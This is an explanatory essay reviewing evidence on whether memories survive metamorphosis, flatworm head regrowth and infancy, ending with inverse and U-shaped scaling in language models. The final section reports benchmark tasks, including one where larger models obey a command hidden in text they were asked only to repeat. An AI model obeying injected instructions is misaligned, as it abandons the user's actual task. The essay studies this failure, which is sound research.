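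The evidence that individual differences in behavior persist through metamorphosis is thin. Part of it is that the average tadpole and the average frog did not differ significantly on most measures, but averages can stay the same even if every individual's rank changes. The correlations between an animal's behavior before and after metamorphosis are more relevant, and they range from 0.29 to 0.51 on five measures. With 17 animals, a correlation has to reach about 0.49 to be statistically significant, and only one does. Repeatability was also low in tadpoles, at 0.15 to 0.21 on the three measures where it was significant, and it was not significant on any measure in young frogs.

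A larger study the next year found no carryover. In *Predation Risk Experienced by Tadpoles Shapes Personalities Before but Not After Metamorphosis* (Płaskonka, Zaborowska and colleagues, 2024), researchers raised 49 moor frogs individually, some in water with the scent of predatory insects and some without. Tadpoles raised with the scent differed consistently in how active they were, with a repeatability of 0.42 before the researchers added any fresh scent to the test. Tadpoles raised without it showed no such consistency. After metamorphosis, larger frogs left a shelter sooner, but neither early exposure to the scent nor behavior as a tadpole predicted how soon a frog would leave.

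This is weaker evidence of a lost disposition than it may seem. Neither the tadpoles nor the young frogs were consistent in their boldness, and a trait that varies from one test to the next can't show a strong correlation across metamorphosis, whether or not metamorphosis changes it. The tadpoles' activity was consistent in some conditions, but the researchers compared it with a different behavior in the frogs, how long they took to leave a shelter.

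Płaskonka and colleagues also tabulate earlier work on amphibians. Lake frogs and spotted salamanders kept some of their behavioral differences through metamorphosis, while common frogs and another sample of moor frogs did not. The studies used different tests, and some measured the animals only once after metamorphosis, so it is too early to say that the species differ.

An animal may also keep learned memories through metamorphosis without keeping its temperament. Bégué and colleagues cite a study in which the behavioral type of mealworm beetle larvae did not predict that of the adults, although mealworm beetles are among the insects that reportedly remember their larval training. A general tendency such as boldness may depend on an animal's hormones, its body size and the danger around it, all of which change when it starts a new way of life.

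### Which animals keep what they learned

The answer depends on the species, and for most of them it rests on one or two studies:

| Animal | What it learned early in life | Did it survive metamorphosis? |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco hornworm moth | To avoid an odor, in the last larval stage | Yes, in one well-controlled study with 27 moths |
| Tobacco hornworm moth | To avoid an odor, in the third larval stage | Not in its behavior, but only 15 moths took the test |
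| Fruit fly | To avoid an odor | Probably not; the positive result of 1994 failed to replicate in 2026 |
| African clawed frog | To avoid something unpleasant | Yes, at least in part, as measured by savings |
| Crested newt | To make a choice for food | Yes |
| Common frog and wood frog | To prefer an odor from the egg | Yes, among those that preferred it as tadpoles |
| European spotted salamander | To trust its keeper | Not in its behavior, in three animals without controls |

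Moths apparently keep memories through metamorphosis and flies seem not to, although the change looks equally drastic from the outside in both. If both results are right, how much an animal changes is a poor guide to what it will remember. It probably matters more whether the particular connections that hold the memory survive, and whether the adult's other neurons can still use them. Biologists have mapped those connections in detail only in the fly.

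## Do flatworms keep memories after losing and regrowing their heads?

Planarians are small freshwater flatworms with a brain of 10,000 to 12,000 neurons at the front of the body. A planarian that loses its head loses its whole brain and has to grow another, whereas an insect keeps many of its neurons through metamorphosis, even if their connections change. If someone cuts a planarian in half, the front piece grows a new tail and the back piece grows a new head. According to Evans's *Are Memories Transferable — or Edible?* (2026), a piece 1/279 the size of the original worm can become a normal adult within weeks.

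Stem cells called neoblasts allow flatworms to regrow their heads. After a cut, they form a bud of new tissue at the wound, while the old tissue reshapes to fit. In *Dugesia japonica*, a species that regrows quickly, a tail piece has a working head and brain after about a week and is a complete worm after two. Until the head grows back, the piece ignores food even when passing right beside it.

A worm that regrows from a tail has a new brain containing none of the old brain's tissue. If it still shows what the original worm learned, some trace must have survived outside the brain. That trace could be in the nervous system, because the tail keeps the nerve cords that run along the body. Worms that regrow from the front piece are a much weaker test because they still have the old brain.

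### McConnell's worms

The psychologist James McConnell and his colleague Robert Thompson reported in 1955 that planarians could learn to expect a shock. In each trial, they turned on a light for three seconds and shocked the worm during the last second. They counted how often the worm contracted or turned its head in the first two seconds, before the shock. Over 150 trials the worms responded more and more often, while worms that got only the light responded less.

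In *The effects of regeneration upon retention of a conditioned response*, McConnell, Jacobson and Kimble (1959) trained each worm until it responded reliably, cut it in half, gave both halves a month to regrow, and trained them again to the same standard. This was a savings test, which measures whether relearning is faster than the original learning. McConnell reports in *Comparative Physiology* (1966) that worms regrown from tails retained as much as worms regrown from heads.

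Several laboratories reported similar results with other kinds of learning. For example, planarians that see the same light 25 times a day gradually stop reacting to it. *Somatic Inheritance of Habituation of Responses to Light in Planarians* (1963) reports that this happened faster in worms that had regrown from animals already used to the light. But two other experimenters found retention only in worms regrown from head pieces. McConnell discounted both results because one experimenter had discarded more than half of the animals before the final test and the other had apparently trained the worms too little.

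#### Claims that worms could eat a memory

McConnell reasoned that if a memory could survive in a tail, it might be stored in a chemical that one worm might be able to pass to another. Hungry planarians eat each other, so in 1961 he and his students cut up trained worms and fed them to untrained ones. An experimenter who didn't know which worms had eaten what then trained the worms that had been fed. Those that had eaten trained worms responded to the light more often than the others from the first 25 trials onward. McConnell's group later reported the same effect after injecting worms with RNA (a molecule related to DNA) taken from trained worms.

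It was never clear that a specific memory had passed between the worms. In an experiment by Arlene Hartry and colleagues, cannibals that had eaten trained worms responded more than cannibals that had eaten untrained ones. But so did cannibals that had eaten worms exposed only to the light, and cannibals that had eaten worms only handled in the training trough. Neither group of eaten worms could have learned that light predicts a shock. McConnell thought the data showed both a specific and a general effect, but a general effect would be enough to explain them.

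In 1964 the biochemists Edward Bennett and Melvin Calvin reported that they had mostly failed to train planarians. McConnell reanalyzed their figures and pointed out that in one experiment the response rate had risen from 18.4% to 60%. This large increase shows learning only if the response rate rose less in worms that received the light and the shock separately.

Researchers got inconsistent results when they tried to repeat the transfer experiments, and later work on rats and other animals was also inconclusive. McConnell closed his laboratory in 1971. Evans quotes the historians Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, who write that memory transfer "was never quite disproved". More recently, researchers have reported transfer in sea slugs and in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but those results don't show that it happens in planarians.

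### The classic training fails in 2026

The experiments on regrown and cannibal worms all depended on the original worms having learned something. Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, tried to reproduce that learning and could not.

They followed a 1967 protocol by Allan Jacobson, one of McConnell's co-authors, because it had the best controls. Twelve worms received the light and shock together, in five blocks of 25 trials. Another 12 received them separately in random order. The second group controls for sensitization, in which a shocked animal may react more strongly to everything. If the worms have learned that light predicts a shock, only the first group should respond to the light more and more often.

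In Jacobson's experiment, the number of responses rose by 1.40 per block, which adds up to between five and six more responses in the last block than in the first. In the new experiment, the number changed by −0.02 per block. The worms that received the light and shock together did not differ significantly from the others.

Kelso and colleagues then tried several other methods:

- They copied a schedule with which researchers at the University of Tasmania had reported success in 2026, using 30 seconds of blue light and only six trials a day. None of the groups improved, although 42 worms went through the training.
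- They replaced the white light with weak ultraviolet light, or the shock with strong ultraviolet light, which makes planarians contract. This didn't work either.
- They used a second species and worms from several places, including the Michigan river where McConnell probably collected some of his.
- For one set of recordings made with the Tasmanian schedule, a computer measured how much each worm's shape differed between periods with and without the light. The difference did not grow faster in worms that received the light and shock together.

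The researchers also found that people often disagree about what a worm has done. In the replication of Jacobson's experiment, two observers gave the same score on 92% of trials, but mostly because both saw no response. When at least one of them saw a contraction, the other agreed only 22% of the time. In a different set of recordings, agreement was 87% for contractions caused by the shock itself. A real learned response should probably have been easier to recognize than the movements the observers were scoring.

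#### How much the failure undercuts the 1959 result

The 1959 experiment used the same basic training as Kelso and colleagues. If that training doesn't teach planarians to expect a shock, the worms had no memory to keep after they were cut, and something else must explain why the regrown worms appeared to relearn faster. Kelso and colleagues did not test regrown worms because they had not managed to train any.

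A failure to replicate can't prove that nobody ever succeeded. Kelso and colleagues cite a review that counted 36 reports of successful light-shock conditioning and seven published failures. Failures are less likely to be published, but several independent laboratories did report success, and some of their experiments were careful. In one that McConnell describes, a light came with a shock that made the worm turn one way, and a vibration came with a shock that made it turn the other way. The worms learned to turn the correct way for each signal, and the result held up when the observer scoring the turns didn't know which way was correct. Sensitization alone would not explain this result, and Kelso and colleagues did not repeat the experiment.

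The old and new experiments could also differ in some detail that nobody recorded. McConnell blamed many failures on equipment that was too clean, because planarians behave erratically without a layer of slime. Kelso and colleagues had other worms slime the trough first, so clean equipment is not the explanation. But they trained their worms in separate lanes, while Jacobson had trained them in groups. The worms may also have changed since the 1960s, though Gershman told Evans that he finds this unlikely.

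Kelso and colleagues conclude only that they could not condition these two species with these methods, so Evans goes further than the evidence in writing that planarians "don't learn". Even so, the light-shock experiments are no longer a sound basis for claiming that memories survive in a tail.

### A familiar floor

The best modern evidence comes from Shomrat and Levin's *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria* (2013), which used no shocks or human scoring. The experiment relied on an earlier finding that planarians start eating sooner in a place they know.

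The researchers kept groups of the planarian *Dugesia japonica* in rough-floored dishes for ten days and fed them there. Control worms spent the same time in smooth dishes with the same food. Each worm was then tested alone in a rough dish with a small smear of liver under a bright blue light. Planarians avoid light, so a worm that stays in it is probably eating. A camera tracked each worm, and a computer recorded how long it took to complete a three-minute stay in the lit quarter of the dish.

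Worms that knew the rough floor were faster than control worms both four days and about two weeks after training. Two weeks is long enough for a worm to regrow its head, so Shomrat and Levin cut the heads off other trained and control worms, well behind the brain, and tested the tails after they had regrown heads.

| Worms tested | Number (trained, control) | Median time in minutes (trained, control) | Finished within 8 minutes (trained, control) |
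|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, after 4 days | 225, 229 | 6.6, 8.3 | 60.4%, 48% |
| Intact, after 12–15 days | 70, 70 | 5.0, 7.0 | 84.2%, 67.1% |
| Regrown, no refresher | 171, 164 | 10.2, 10.3 | No significant difference |
| Regrown, with refresher | 106, 104 | 7.2, 8.3 | 79.5%, 64.5% |

Without a refresher, the regrown worms showed no sign of remembering. To look for savings, Shomrat and Levin put other regrown worms, both trained and control, in the rough dish for a single session with as much liver as they could eat, and tested them four days later. This time the trained worms were faster than the controls. Both groups had the same session, so the refresher alone cannot explain the difference.

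#### How strong is the effect?

The groups are large for this kind of work, and the automatic tracking avoids the disagreements that Kelso and colleagues found between observers. But the effect in regrown worms is small. The trained worms were one minute faster on average, while individual times had a standard deviation of nearly six minutes.

The statistical evidence is also modest. Shomrat and Levin used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. They had reason to predict that trained worms would be faster, but the p-value for the difference in feeding times was 0.027, and a two-tailed test would roughly double it to 0.054, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The share of worms that finished within eight minutes gives stronger evidence, but Shomrat and Levin don't justify the eight-minute cutoff.

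It is also uncertain whether the refresher mattered. On average, the trained worms were 1.0 minute faster than the controls with a refresher and 0.3 minutes slower without one. These results differ by 1.3 minutes, but the standard error of that difference is also about 1.3 minutes, so chance could easily have produced it. The experiments therefore do not show that a hidden memory needed the refresher to bring it out. They could equally reflect a weak effect that reached significance in one experiment and not in the other.

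The Harvard failure is not evidence against this result. Kelso and colleagues tried to teach worms that one event predicts another, using a shock or strong ultraviolet light as punishment, whereas Shomrat and Levin let worms get used to a place where they ate. Shomrat and Levin also used a different species, *Dugesia japonica*, which they chose as the most suitable after considering both of the Harvard species. Their result doesn't support the 1959 finding either, since that finding depends on a different kind of learning.

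No independent laboratory appears to have repeated the 2013 experiment. Even *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, a later paper that Levin co-wrote, calls the survival of memories after decapitation a "provocative idea, which demands additional study".

### Sugar, cocaine and regrown tails

In April 2026, Samuel, Hakes and colleagues reported in *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria* that a preference learned with sugar survived in regrown tails.

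Untrained worms prefer rough surfaces. During half an hour in a dish with a rough half and a smooth half, 15 of them averaged 1,026 seconds on the rough side and 774 on the smooth side. The researchers then placed worms on a smooth surface in sugar solution for 30 minutes a day. After 12 days, the worms spent 1,193 seconds on the smooth side and 607 on the rough side.

The researchers cut six trained worms in half and waited seven days. The worms that grew from tails spent significantly more time on the smooth side, as did those that grew from heads, though both results were only just significant (p = 0.048 and 0.046). The sample was very small, and there was no comparison group of untrained worms that had also regrown. Such a group would have helped show whether regrowing a body might itself change which surface a worm prefers.

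The only comparison group was six worms given the sugar together with a drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. These worms should not have learned to prefer the smooth surface. The paper gives contradictory accounts of what they did after regrowing. In the main description, most preferred the rough surface, but in the follow-up analysis, they spent more time on the smooth one. If the follow-up analysis is right, worms that had not learned the preference behaved like those that had, so the experiment is not evidence of memory.

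Samuel and colleagues also tested pieces immediately after cutting. After half an hour, 27 of 30 pieces from trained worms were on the smooth side, compared with 4 of 20 pieces from untrained worms. However, the trained pieces had started on the rough side and the untrained pieces on the smooth side. Most pieces in both groups ended up opposite where they started, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from training. The researchers treat this test only as supporting evidence, because a fresh injury can affect behavior in many ways.

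In *Probing the Limits of Memory*, a master's thesis from Wellington, Forde (2025) tested whether a flatworm's tail could retain a learned action. Worms in a Y-shaped maze received cocaine or methamphetamine when they entered the arm they had liked less. Forde then cut them in half, let them regrow for 14 days and tested them. The next day, Forde gave them the drug again in case it brought the memory back. Forde found no conclusive evidence that the tails had retained the learned action. But only two experiments gave preliminary evidence that intact worms had learned the task, and two others did not, so there may have been little to retain.

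### What else could survive in a tail?

Training can change an animal's body in ways that affect its later behavior without storing what it learned. Any experiment on regrown worms has to rule out such changes.

Sensitization is the main concern in experiments with shocks. If repeated shocks make the nerves or muscles in the tail more excitable, the regrown worm might contract more readily at a light without remembering that light predicts a shock. Regrowth may also make worms more reactive. McConnell describes an experiment by VanDeventer and Ratner in which regrown worms that had never been trained responded about as much as regrown worms that had. He suspected that a long period in the dark had made all of them unusually sensitive to light. A regrown worm's responses are therefore weak evidence of memory unless researchers compare them with those of worms that received the light and shock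 separately and then regrew under the same conditions.

The 2013 experiment avoids this problem because it used no shocks, and trained and control worms moved at similar speeds. But ten days on a rough floor could make the skin or the nerves near it less sensitive to roughness. If the body stayed less sensitive while the head regrew, the worm might be less disturbed by the test dish and start eating sooner. Shomrat and Levin discuss a version of this idea, in which altered nerves outside the brain help the new brain learn faster during the refresher. They consider it less likely because finding food under a bright light is a complex behavior that the brain controls.

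That argument is not very strong. The control worms also found the food and stayed in the light, so the complex behavior does not have to come from the training. Only the average difference of one minute needs explaining, and a small change in sensitivity might be enough to cause it.

A better test would train some worms on rough floors and others on smooth ones, then test both groups on both surfaces. If each group ate sooner on the surface it was trained on, a general change in appetite or health could not explain it. Researchers could also compare worms fed on the rough floor with worms that spent as long there but were only fed elsewhere, to separate a memory of the place from a change in the skin.

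Even a change in the skin or nerves would mean that an effect of experience had outlasted the brain. In the broad sense, the worm would have kept a disposition to eat sooner on rough floors. But this would not show that the tail had stored a memory and passed it to the new brain, the claim planarians are famous for.

The 1959 result and the transfer experiments that followed are very weak evidence that memories survive decapitation, because the training they relied on now fails under careful conditions. The 2013 result is some evidence, but the effect was small and came from one laboratory, and the 2026 sugar experiment is too small and inconsistent to confirm it. Planarians may keep memories after regrowing their heads, but the evidence so far is too weak to support any broader argument.

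## Are forgotten infant memories erased, or can they be recovered?

Most people remember nothing from before the age of three or four, according to The Transmitter's *Infant memories* (2026). Sigmund Freud named this gap infantile amnesia. The passage of time doesn't explain it, because people are missing the same years whether they are 20 or 70, as BOLD's *Why can’t we remember our early childhoods?* points out.

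Rodents have the same gap. In the usual experiment, researchers put a mouse in a chamber, shock its feet, and later put it back to see how much of the time it freezes in fear. In *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice*, Guskjolen, Kenney and colleagues (2018) trained mice that were 17 days old. A day later they froze as much as mice trained as adults, but after 15, 30 or 90 days they hardly froze at all, while the mice trained as adults still froze 61–72% of the time. Young children's lack of language or of a sense of self, which psychologists have blamed for the human gap, can't be the complete explanation if mice forget too.

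A young brain reorganizes as it grows, and what it learned early stops showing in behavior. This differs from U-shaped learning because the memory does not normally come back. But researchers can mark the cells that took part in the learning and stimulate them weeks later. This is a far more direct test of whether the memory survives than anyone has managed with flatworms.

### Failed storage or failed retrieval?

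Forgotten infant memories have two main explanations, storage failure and retrieval failure. In storage failure, the infant brain either never makes a lasting record or makes one and later overwrites it, while in retrieval failure the record survives but is hidden.

Freud believed that the mind represses early memories because they are too emotional, which would make forgetting them a kind of retrieval failure. Many later psychologists preferred a storage explanation, arguing that the hippocampus, a brain region critical for remembering events, is too immature in infancy to form lasting memories.

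Infants do store memories, since young mice remember the shock for at least a day. According to Scientific American, there is also some evidence that a six-year-old can remember events from before her first birthday and later forget them, which would mean that her brain had recorded them. It is harder to determine what happens to these memories afterward.

### What causes the forgetting?

One possible cause of infant forgetting is the growth of new neurons. The hippocampus produces them quickly in infancy, and as they connect to existing circuits they may weaken or replace older connections. In 2014 Katherine Akers, Paul Frankland and colleagues tested this by speeding up neuron growth in adult mice and slowing it in infant mice. They used shocks to teach the adults to fear a place, then gave half of them running wheels, because exercise increases the production of new neurons, Research2Reality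 reports. The memory faded in the adults that exercised. Infant mice rarely remember the shock for more than a day, but those given a drug that slowed neuron growth remembered it for a week, according to Scientific American. Exercise and drugs have many other effects, but those effects are unlikely to explain both results.

Alessio Travaglia and colleagues proposed in 2016 that infancy is a critical period for the hippocampus, when experience shapes how it matures and develops its ability to learn. A follow-up study in rats, *Mechanisms of critical period in the hippocampus underlie object location learning* (2018), found that learning an object's location changed the mix of receptors in the hippocampus, as expected in a critical period. When the researchers injected a growth factor into the hippocampus right after training, the memory lasted.

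A mother's immune response during pregnancy can also keep male mice from forgetting. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, Power, Stewart and colleagues (2023) injected pregnant mice with a substance that imitates a viral infection. Their male offspring still froze 8 and 15 days after training, but their female offspring forgot as usual. The males were also less sociable and behaved more repetitively, which is why researchers use this treatment as a model of autism. The injection had no effect on forgetting when the mothers lacked the gene for one immune signaling molecule. Activating the young mice's immune systems after birth also had no effect on forgetting.

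This led the same laboratory to study microglia, immune cells in the brain that help shape its connections. In *Microglial activity during postnatal development is required for infantile amnesia in mice*, Stewart, Zielke and colleagues (2026) gave infant mice minocycline, an antibiotic that makes microglia less active. A day after training, treated and untreated mice froze equally. After eight days, the treated mice froze more, but only in the place where they had been shocked. A second drug, which blocks a receptor that microglia use to communicate with neurons, had a similar effect.

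The Transmitter's *Microglia implicated in infantile amnesia* reports doubts about this study. Minocycline affects cells other than microglia, and the microglia researcher Anna Molofsky says she doesn't know "what you can conclude from minocycline at all." The second drug is more specific, which partly addresses her objection. But the mice received both drugs until the day of the test, so the drugs could have made the memory easier to retrieve rather than stopped the forgetting. The results are also hard to reduce to a rule that microglia cause forgetting, because minocycline made the offspring of immune-activated mothers forget, and these mice normally remember.

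These explanations are compatible. Frankland told The Transmitter that anything that destabilizes the circuits could make early memories less accessible. *We remember little to nothing of early childhood* (McLain, 2026) describes another mouse study, which found that the brain's memory center starts out densely connected and becomes more precise later. This change may also contribute to the forgetting.

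All of these treatments keep a mouse from forgetting. They show that infantile amnesia is not inevitable, but they do not show what happens to the memory once a mouse has forgotten it.

### Bringing back a fear with light

To find out, Guskjolen and colleagues tagged the cells that were active while infant mice learned. The mice carried a gene for a light-sensitive protein, and a drug given at the time of training permanently switched the gene on, but only in cells active then. The researchers could later make those cells fire by shining light on them.

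They trained the mice at 17 days old, waited 15 days for them to forget, and put them back in the training chamber. There they switched a laser on and off over the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus that produces new neurons. They also tested mice with other cells tagged or with none:

| Cells tagged | Light | Did the mice freeze? |
|---|---|---|
| Those active while learning to fear the chamber | On | Yes |
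| Those active while learning to fear the chamber | Off | Very little |
| None | On | No |
| Those active in the home cage | On | No |
| Those active in a different, harmless place | On | No |

The controls matter because stimulation can mimic a memory, as it did in Yang and colleagues' fruit flies. The light alone did not frighten the mice, and neither did stimulating arbitrary cells in the dentate gyrus. The fear returned only when the researchers stimulated cells that had been active during the original training.

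The light also worked 30 and 90 days after training. By then the mice were adults, and without the light they showed almost no sign of the memory. The experiments were small, with 13 mice in the 90-day test, but the result was the same at all three delays.

The recovery was only partial. With the light on, the mice froze 14–24% of the time, far less than the 61–72% of mice trained as adults. Guskjolen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

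- The light makes all the tagged cells fire together, which probably differs from the pattern during natural recall.
- The infant brain may never have stored the memory as thoroughly in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where adult memories gradually become established.
- Part of the original trace may have disappeared.

The light activated about three quarters or more of the tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, so weak stimulation is an unlikely explanation. The experiment can't distinguish between the three reasons. Guskjolen and colleagues conclude that infantile forgetting is most likely a mixture of failed storage and failed retrieval.

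The mice also stopped freezing when the light went off, so the stimulation brought the behavior back only temporarily and did not restore their ability to recall the memory without it.

### Where retrieval breaks down

Power and colleagues used a similar method to compare two groups of mice. Both groups had visited a chamber at 17 days old, but only one group had received shocks there. At 63 days old, in a different chamber, the light made the shocked mice freeze but not the others. The researchers had tagged about the same number of cells in both groups, so the difference must come from what happened to the mice in infancy.

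They also examined which cells became active when the mice returned to the original chamber without light stimulation. Three days after training, the tagged cells became active more often than expected by chance, but in adulthood they no longer did. When the researchers stimulated the tagged cells in the dentate gyrus of the adult mice, tagged cells in other regions also became active, including in the amygdala, which is important for fear. So the cells and many of the links between them had survived, but the sight and smell of the chamber no longer activated them, which is good evidence that retrieval had failed.

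Freezing is a crude measure, because a mouse might freeze out of general fear without remembering any particular place. Power and colleagues tested other kinds of memory. Mice normally spend more time exploring a new object than a familiar one, but infant mice lose this preference within eight days. Adult mice that received three minutes of light just before the test preferred the new object again. In another task, infant mice learned which hole on a round platform led to an escape. As adults, after the light, they searched most around where that hole had been. They spent significantly more time in that quarter of the platform than in two of the others, though not the third. Fear can't explain either result. The light was off during both tests, so its effect must have lasted at least a few minutes.

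#### Attaching a new fear to an old place

Power and colleagues also report that they permanently reinstated a lost memory. Infant mice explored chamber A without being shocked. Once the mice were adults, the researchers put them in a different chamber and shocked them while using light to stimulate the cells tagged in A. The mice later froze in A, where they had never been shocked, more than control mice that had not received the light. They did not freeze unusually often in a third chamber.

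The mice no longer needed the light to respond to A, which suggests that the original sights and smells could reach the old trace again. But the fear itself was new. The researchers had revived what the mice knew about a place and attached a false memory to it. "Reinstated" is therefore a misleading word for the behavior, though a fair one for the underlying trace. (The same problem arises when a neural network regains a lost behavior after a little extra training, since the training may have added some of it.)

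### A memory that became easier to recover

In *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that in the retrosplenial cortex, which helps adults store long-term memories, the infant memories of mice became easier to recover with time. If the memories had simply decayed, they should have become harder to recover. The researchers tagged the retrosplenial cells that were active when 17-day-old mice learned to fear a chamber, and later used a drug to make those cells more active.

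The drug had no effect on the mice's fear after 7 days, but after 33 days it made them freeze much more, and more in the original chamber than in a different one. Activating tagged cells in two other brain regions did not have this effect. Over the same period, the tagged cells lost many of the tiny spines through which they receive signals, as normally happens during development. Jin and colleagues think this loss of spines may make the old memory trace usable, but they have shown only that the two changes happen over the same period.

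Another possible explanation is that after 33 days the tagged cells had had more time to produce the receptor the drug acts on. In adult mice, however, about a week was enough for a similar treatment to improve memory, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

The reorganization may have made a hidden memory easier to reach artificially, even though the mice still couldn't reach it on their own.

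### Reminders

Artificial stimulation shows that a trace of the memory exists, but it doesn't show whether an animal can ever recover the memory in ordinary life. The evidence on that question comes from reminders.

In the classic experiment, from 1966, Byron Campbell and Julian Jaynes gave young rats shocks in one compartment of a box, then a single shock there each week. A month after the first training, these rats still feared the compartment, while rats given only the early training or only the weekly shocks showed little fear. The weekly shocks were thus too weak to teach the fear by themselves, but they kept the memory from fading. This is different from recovering a memory that the animal has already lost.

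Later studies did find recovery. The 2018 rat study reports that a reminder restored young rats' memory of an object's location after they had stopped showing it. But Guskjolen and colleagues note that earlier attempts to revive infant memories with reminders or drugs had worked only after fairly short delays. One drug restored a fear in rats 10 days after training but not 60 days after. In all of these experiments, returning to the place of the shock, the most natural reminder, usually didn't revive the mice's memory.

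### What researchers have shown in people

Researchers can't tag cells in a baby's brain, so the human evidence is mostly about whether infants form memories and how long they keep them.

In 2025 Tristan Yates, Nick Turk-Browne and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 infants aged four months to two years. Each infant saw a new face, object or scene, then several other pictures, and then the first picture next to one they had never seen, according to Cosmos' *Study offers new clues to why we don’t remember being a baby*. The researchers treated a longer look at the old picture as a sign that the infant recognized it. According to Columbia University, infants were more likely to look longer at the old picture if their hippocampus had been more active when they first saw it. Babies can apparently form such memories from about the age of one.

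This is evidence against the idea that the infant hippocampus can't record experiences at all. But the infants only had to remember the pictures within a scanning session, so the study didn't test whether the memories survive for years. In Scientific American's *We Make Memories as Babies*, Yates calls their survival into adulthood "one really cool possibility." Turk-Browne described it to The Scientist as an "almost sci-fi possibility."

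RT en Español's *Los bebés sí recuerdan* (2026) describes a larger study in which researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin tested 388 children aged between one and a half and two. A puppet called Corky hid in one of four boxes when the walls showed a tropical landscape, and in a different box when they showed an underwater scene. The children came back a day later, and again after one, three or six months.

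Among the children who found both hiding places after a day, about 32% could still do so months later. Another 23% remembered only part, such as the right box but not its scene. The remaining 45% showed no reliable memory. A child picking a box at random for each scene would get both right only about 6% of the time, which means many of the children clearly remembered. Neither age nor vocabulary made much difference, and the researchers don't know why the children varied so much.

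The results show that some toddlers keep a detailed memory for months, but a direct test can't show whether the others lost theirs. This doesn't establish RT en Español's conclusion that early memories become harder to reach rather than being erased.

Some early memories may seem lost because children can't put them into words, a problem that has no parallel in mice. *Infant Recall* (Selim, 2002) describes an experiment in which Gabrielle Simcock and Harlene Hayne let toddlers play with a machine that had levers, lights and sounds, and asked them about it a year later. The children had learned many more words by then, but none used any of the new words to describe it. They evidently remembered something but seemed unable to express it in words they had learned after playing with the machine.

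In people, researchers have shown that infants form memories and that some toddlers keep them for months, but not that an adult can recover a forgotten memory from infancy, either naturally or through stimulation. BBC Science Focus' *The mystery of your ‘baby amnesia’ just got even weirder* reports that Turk-Browne's group plans to look for traces of these memories with home videos filmed from a baby's point of view. Later, in a scanner, the children will watch their own videos and another child's. The comparison is essential because any child could learn about an event by watching a film of it.

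#### No support for recovered memories in therapy

The mouse experiments do not prove Freud's idea that psychotherapy might in principle recover repressed memories from early childhood. The researchers knew exactly what had happened to each mouse, had tagged the relevant cells at the time, and needed a laser or a drug to reactivate them. Even then, most mice recovered only part of the original response.

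The same experiments also give reasons to distrust recovered memories. In Power and colleagues' study, mice came to fear a chamber where they had never been hurt, and in Yang and colleagues' study, misleading reminders gave flies false memories. An adult in therapy who seems to remember an event from infancy may have built the memory from family stories, photographs or the therapist's questions. Without an independent record of the event, neither the patient nor the therapist can tell whether even a vivid memory is real.

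## Do language models get worse before they get better as they grow?

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. Its prediction error falls steadily as developers make it larger and train it on more text, and most of its other abilities improve too. But on some tasks, performance gets worse as models get larger or train for longer, which researchers call inverse scaling. When performance falls with size over some range and then rises again, they call it U-shaped scaling. The graph looks like that of a child learning "went", but its points may come from several networks instead of one.

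### Eleven tasks that larger models got wrong

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report that contestants submitted 99 entries, which the organizers tested on several series of models. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000. None won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, often because the failures had no clear real-world consequences. The winning tasks are easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

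In one task, Redefine, the tester tells the model to redefine π as 462 and then asks for the first digit of π. The correct answer is 4, but the first digit of π's usual value is 3. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to "4" and "3" and counts the more probable one as its answer, so guessing scores 50%. In every series of models, the smallest did better than chance and the largest did worse than the smallest.

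In Memo Trap, a model is told to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and is given the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow", although the actual proverb ends in "fonder". In most model series, performance fell steadily with size. A small model that has barely learned the proverb is less likely to write "fonder", so its better score probably reflects unfamiliarity with the proverb more than an ability to follow the instruction.

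McKenzie and colleagues sorted the eleven tasks by what they thought caused the failures:

| Proposed cause | Task | Correct response | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning | Use its ordinary meaning |
| Strong prior | Memo Trap | End a famous phrase differently | Recite the original |
| Strong prior | Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence with its typo | Fix the typo |
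| Strong prior | Prompt Injection | Repeat or capitalize a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command |
| Unwanted imitation | Modus Tollens | Accept the argument "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Reject it |
| Distractor task | Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue it |
| Distractor task | NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Ignore the "not" |
| Distractor task | Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Round to that many decimal places |
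| Distractor task | Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds information | Choose the one that repeats the prompt |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome |
| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation | Copy the answer to the previous one |

A strong prior is something the model memorized in training that outweighs the instructions in the prompt. Unwanted imitation occurs because the training text contains human errors, which a better predictor reproduces more faithfully. A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. In the last group, the examples in the prompt are correct but suggest a wrong shortcut. In Hindsight Neglect, for instance, every good bet in the examples wins and every bad one loses, but the final question breaks this pattern.

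The high scores of small models can be accidental, as with Sabatelli's untrained network. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that says "Yes" to everything scores 100%. Small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%, but the difference may only reflect which word they favored.

### When still larger models recover

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same tasks to Google's PaLM models, which had 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Performance was now U-shaped on six of the eleven tasks. It still got worse with size on four (Redefine, Prompt Injection, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown) and improved with size on Repetitive Algebra.

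Wei and colleagues suggest that small models score near chance because they can do neither the real task nor the distractor task. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, so they consistently give the wrong answer. The largest models can ignore the distractor task and do the real one. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

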